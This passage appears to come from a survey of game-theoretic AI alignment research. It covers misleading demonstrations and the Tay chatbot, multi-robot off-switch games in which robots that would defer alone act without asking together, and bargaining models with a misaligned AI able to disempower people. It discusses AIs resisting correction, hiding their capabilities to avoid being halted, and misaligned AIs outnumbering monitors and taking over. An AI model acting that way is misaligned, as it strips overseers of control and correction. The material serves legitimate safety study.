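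Misleading a robot through demonstrations isn't difficult either. Suppose a robot decides how to divide its time by averaging two people's demonstrations. If one person wants it to spend 60% of its time in the garden and the other's demonstration spends 20% there, the first can get 60% by demonstrating 100%. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with the same main title, gives a fast algorithm for finding the best misleading demonstration against a common type of learning robot.

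### Making demonstrations matter

The proposed remedy is for the robot to learn from actions that affect the person who takes them. Suppose three people each cook a dish, and the robot then makes the most common one, choosing at random to break ties. The first person has the same tastes as before, and the other two make pasta and salad. If she makes curry, all three dishes tie and she expects (0.6 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or about 0.33, from the robot's dinner. If she makes pasta, the robot makes pasta too and she gets 0.4, so she has a reason to pretend she prefers pasta.

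But if she also has to eat what she cooks, and that meal counts as much as the robot's, curry is worth 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 and pasta 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she cooks curry, her favorite. Someone who valued the dishes at 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 would still pretend to prefer her second choice, because she would get 0.9 instead of 0.83. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that in such a vote with three people and three options, a third of all possible preferences give someone a reason to lie when only the robot's choice affects her, and a ninth do when her own choice counts as much as the robot's.

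Repeating the demonstrations strengthens the effect. If the first person cooks T times before the robot makes a single dinner, showing pasta half the time loses her 0.2 × T/2. She can't gain more than 0.6 from the robot's dinner, so once T is above 6 she does best to make curry most of the time. In general, people are honest under any procedure if their own actions matter enough to them compared with the robot's. But in one simulated navigation task, the strategic person became honest only when her own path counted more than 100 times as much as the robot's.

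Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the tweets it received, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. But this solution requires people to do much of the work themselves, and a robot is most useful when they don't have to.

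Honest demonstrations may also reveal too little. The two people in the dinner example would cook curry and salad, and a robot that saw only this would never learn that pasta is the best compromise. It would lose 0.2 at every dinner, however long it watched. With one person, the robot only needs to see her favourite. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot work with each person in turn and allow each dish only once per person. People who prefer rewards sooner will then choose dishes from best to worst, which reveals their whole ranking. The robot chooses partly at random, with better odds for dishes that people rank highly. With M options, the best possible total is at most √(M log M) times this method's average total, up to a constant factor. In the dinner example, the method averages about 0.66 out of a possible 0.8, because a ranking doesn't show how much someone likes her second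 choice.

### Robots that defer alone but not together

Several robots serving one human can also interfere with each other, even if they all share her payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot unsure what the human wants has a reason to let her decide. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether two such robots will still let her decide when each also has to consider what the other does.

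In the simplest example, the human sometimes makes mistakes, and she allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵁ). Each robot's belief about the value of its own action is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A robot on its own waits for her decision if the mean is between −0.5 and 0.5. For any positive x, the human is eˣ times as likely to block an action worth −x as one worth x. If the mean is 0.5, the action is eˣ times as likely to be worth x as −x, so what the robot gains when she blocks bad actions equals what it loses when she blocks good ones. With a higher mean, good actions are more likely and the robot does better to act without waiting.

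Suppose the mean is 0.4 for both robots, so each would wait if the other were switched off. Suppose also that the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If one robot acts, the other's action adds 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 on average. This is above 0.5, so the second robot acts too. The same holds with the roles reversed, so both robots acting without asking is an equilibrium.

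Agrawal and colleagues prove that if joint actions are worth exactly the sum of their parts, any number of robots that would each wait alone will also wait together. Even a small bonus or penalty for acting together can break this result. Robots that would each wait alone can fail to wait together only if the human makes errors, because a human who never errs picks the best available combination, and waiting only gives her more combinations to choose from.

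Differing beliefs make things worse. In another example, two robots each control an advertising campaign, and if both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60. Each robot expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Either robot would wait for the human if it were alone, but in the only equilibrium where neither randomises, both launch without asking. They expect payoffs of −0.10 and 0.10, though each would expect about 0.4 if both waited. Each launches because, if it waited, the human might run only the other campaign, which the robot believes is harmful. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already noted that robots with the same goal can conflict if they hold different beliefs about it.

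Agrawal and colleagues assume that the robots choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. If the two advertising robots could share their evidence and came to expect 0 from each campaign, one launching without asking would not give the other a reason to do the same. A developer who tests each robot separately would see both defer, and would discover the problem only by testing them together.

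## Bargaining with an AI that no longer needs people

In most of the games so far, the human could switch the robot off, ignore its advice or go to another provider. An AI that could prevent all this would be more like a rival power. If its goals differ from people's, both sides might still gain from trade, as buyers and sellers do without sharing aims.

### Replacing attack with trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. They consider a misaligned AI that can plan strategically and has some chance of winning a conflict with people. Its owner gains by deleting or retraining it, because a better-aligned replacement is worth more, and the AI can't achieve its goals if that happens. Salib and Goldstein treat humanity and the AI as one player each. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining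 it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means permanently disempowering people. People's payoff comes first:

| | AI: ignores | AI: attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People: ignore** | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
| **People: attack** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. This is another prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

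A legal right not to be deleted could help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose the right gives the AI 1,500 if it obeys while people exploit it, and leaves people with 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer exploiting it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people would need more than 3,000. People would also gain by withdrawing the right later, so the AI has little reason to rely on it.

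Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs that no longer need people the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. No court could enforce an agreement not to attack, because after an attack there might be no courts left. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. If each side gains 3 from every trade, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a surprise attack.

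Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. That is true only if both sides are very patient. With a discount factor of γ per trade, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful partner only if γ is above 0.9994. A less patient player would do better to attack at once. Neither side can know which trade will be the last, either, for the same reason that cooperation unravels in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

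Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein point out. The players are now in the position of the two hunters, who catch the deer only if each trusts the other to stay. If lasting trade is worth V and the other side will trade with probability q, trading is better than attacking when

qV > 5000q + 1000(1 − q), or q > 1000/(V − 4000).

At V = 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will trade. At 6,000 it must be more than 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while people could still take what the AI produces. Giving up that option would be a credible sign that people intend to trade.

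Rights could also make the AI more dangerous by letting it accumulate wealth. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also impose duties, such as disclosing how the AI uses its computing power. A violation may do no immediate harm, so the penalty would depend on how much it helps the AI gain power. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, likewise expects an AI with legal rights to have less reason to hide its goals and more reason to negotiate openly.

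### What each side gets if talks fail

A peaceful bargain can still be bad for people. In another example by Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects 40% from fighting and prefers any peaceful split that gives it more. But if the AI's chance of winning were 90%, people would expect only 8% from fighting, so they would be better off accepting a peaceful split that left them with 9%.

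Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when a bargain leaves people better off than they were before AI. The model has one unit of resources, of which people get a share x and the AI gets the rest. It has these parts:

- *Human payoff*: people get 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. This is the *pre-AI baseline*.
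- *Capability* (κ): the AI's output per unit of resources when it has full human support. It has this support only if people get a large enough share to sustain human labour and institutions.
- *Independence* (θ, which here is not a reward parameter): the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human support. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need people.
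- *Alignment* (α): the weight the AI's payoff puts on human welfare. The payoff is (1 − α) times its own output plus α times the human payoff.
- *Failed talks*: people lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff, and the AI produces alone with all the resources.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so s = 4. People then need a quarter of the resources to match their earlier welfare. Suppose also that a tenth is enough to sustain human labour and institutions, and that the AI doesn't care about people at all, so α = 0. With human support, the AI produces κ(1 − x). Alone, it produces κθ. It therefore gains from an agreement only if x is below 1 − θ. People gain compared with the time before AI only if x is above 1/4. Both can gain only if

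θ < 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

If people needed less than a tenth to match their earlier welfare, the limit would instead be 0.9, because sustaining their work takes a tenth. Capability cancels out because it multiplies the AI's output by the same factor with or without people.

Whether people actually get a quarter depends on how the two sides bargain. Mohseni uses a standard solution by the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get if talks failed, with extra weight for the side with more bargaining power. With equal bargaining power and δ = 0.5, the model gives these results:

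| Independence θ | Limit on people's share | Agreed share | Human payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

People's payoff falls below 0.63 once θ passes about 0.54, well before trade can no longer help them. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives people only the one-tenth share needed to keep them working, and their payoff is 0.33 even if the AI can produce nothing without them. Competition among AIs for human partners would raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ.

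People can also gain leverage by threatening to impose losses. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. In Mohseni's model, when the AI is fully independent, such a threat can restore people's earlier welfare only if carrying it out would destroy more than a quarter of the AI's potential output. A loss of 30 units is enough when that output is 100, but not when it is 1,000. An AI that pays people only because of a threat would still be better off without those people.

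### How much the AI has to care

Once θ reaches 1 and people have no effective threat, their welfare depends on α. Leaving them a quarter of the resources reduces the AI's output by κ/4 and raises the human payoff from 0 to 0.63. The AI gains from this on balance only if 0.63α exceeds (1 − α)κ/4, however the two sides bargain.

An AI with all the bargaining power needs a higher α to give people more than a quarter of the resources, because it weighs each small transfer separately. When people have a quarter, a small increase is worth 4/e, or about 1.47, to them per unit of resources and reduces the AI's output by κ per unit. The AI will give them more only if 1.47α exceeds (1 − α)κ, so α must be above κ/(κ + 1.47).

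| Capability κ | Minimum α under any bargain | Minimum α if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The exact values of α depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so an α of 0.9 means little by itself. But in any fixed units, the required α approaches 1 as κ grows. The earlier bounds for nearly equal payoffs don't help, because at any fixed α below 1 the difference between the two payoffs grows with κ.

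This result assumes that the AI's goals are *insatiable*, meaning that the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI, relative to its value to people, grows without limit. An AI that searches for prime numbers has such a goal, since there are infinitely many to find and a more capable AI finds more with each chip. If the value of extra resources to the AI stopped growing at κ = 10, an α just above 0.87 would always be enough. The same would be true if κ and s kept growing at the same rate from κ = 10 and s = 4. After both had grown tenfold, people would need only a fortieth of the resources.

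Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. When the AI's independence, its bargaining power and people's losses from failed talks were all high, the median required α was 0.984 with insatiable goals and 0.511 without them. Mohseni notes that these medians depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters and are not probabilities.

A high α may also be hard to maintain, because AIs that keep more resources for themselves may spread faster than AIs that share them. If aligned AIs give people a quarter of their resources, misaligned ones spread unless penalties take at least a quarter of theirs on average. If the penalty is half of an AI's resources, monitors must catch at least half of the misaligned AIs. Suppose aligned AIs do the monitoring and would catch 90% of the first few misaligned ones. If the detection rate falls in proportion to the share of monitors replaced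 by misaligned AIs, misaligned AIs take over once they make up more than 44% of the population.

### Reasons the bargain might hold

One reply is that people may stay useful even if AI is better at every task. Salib and Goldstein compare the AI to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that half hour. If chips limit what the AI can do, it may likewise pay people to maintain its servers. If energy is the limit, people compete with it for that energy, and it may gain by letting them starve.

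In a discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Someone replying on the article's behalf said this depends on whether people keep some such advantage. But in Mohseni's model, people can be useful to the AI and still get less than they need. If they add only 5% to the AI's output, it will give them at most 5% of the resources. That is too little if they need a quarter, but it could be enough if AI made resources 40 times as productive in human hands, because they would then need only 2.5%. Workers who compete to supply the same thing may also bid their share down to what they would get without a deal, so most of the gain may go to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere.

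Another reply is that law could protect people whatever the AI values. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on income from what they own, as retired people do, if everyone accepts the same laws. Mohseni answers that contract and property rights bind the AI only while it gains more from trade than from violating them. After that, someone has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is another AI, people's protection depends on how much that AI cares about them.

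People might therefore try to bind the AI while they still have leverage. Suppose they can halt AI development and keep their current bargain. If they expect a stronger AI to offer worse terms, they will halt, even when both sides would prefer some later split. The AI can't credibly promise that split, because it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. In Mohseni's example, people halt wastefully in 65% of the possible later situations if α is 0, and in 86% if α is 0.8. Moderate alignment makes the problem worse because it improves the current bargain, so people have more to lose. The problem disappears once α reaches 0.998. An AI may also hide its abilities, whether or not it is aligned, if it expects people to halt it when they discover them.

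A third reply, which Mohseni attributes to Barnett, is that an AI needing nothing from people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything from people, δ is 0 and people keep their earlier welfare. That condition seems plausible for an AI with modest goals. An AI with insatiable goals could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

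People may also care about being able to correct the AI, and even an AI with modest goals has a reason to resist correction. Suppose people value control as much as consumption, and the AI fully achieves its goal unless they correct it. If full control gives them a 50% chance of correcting it, an AI with all the bargaining power will leave them in control only if α is at least 1/2. If correction always works, α must be at least 2/3, so the AI has to care more about people to accept more effective oversight.
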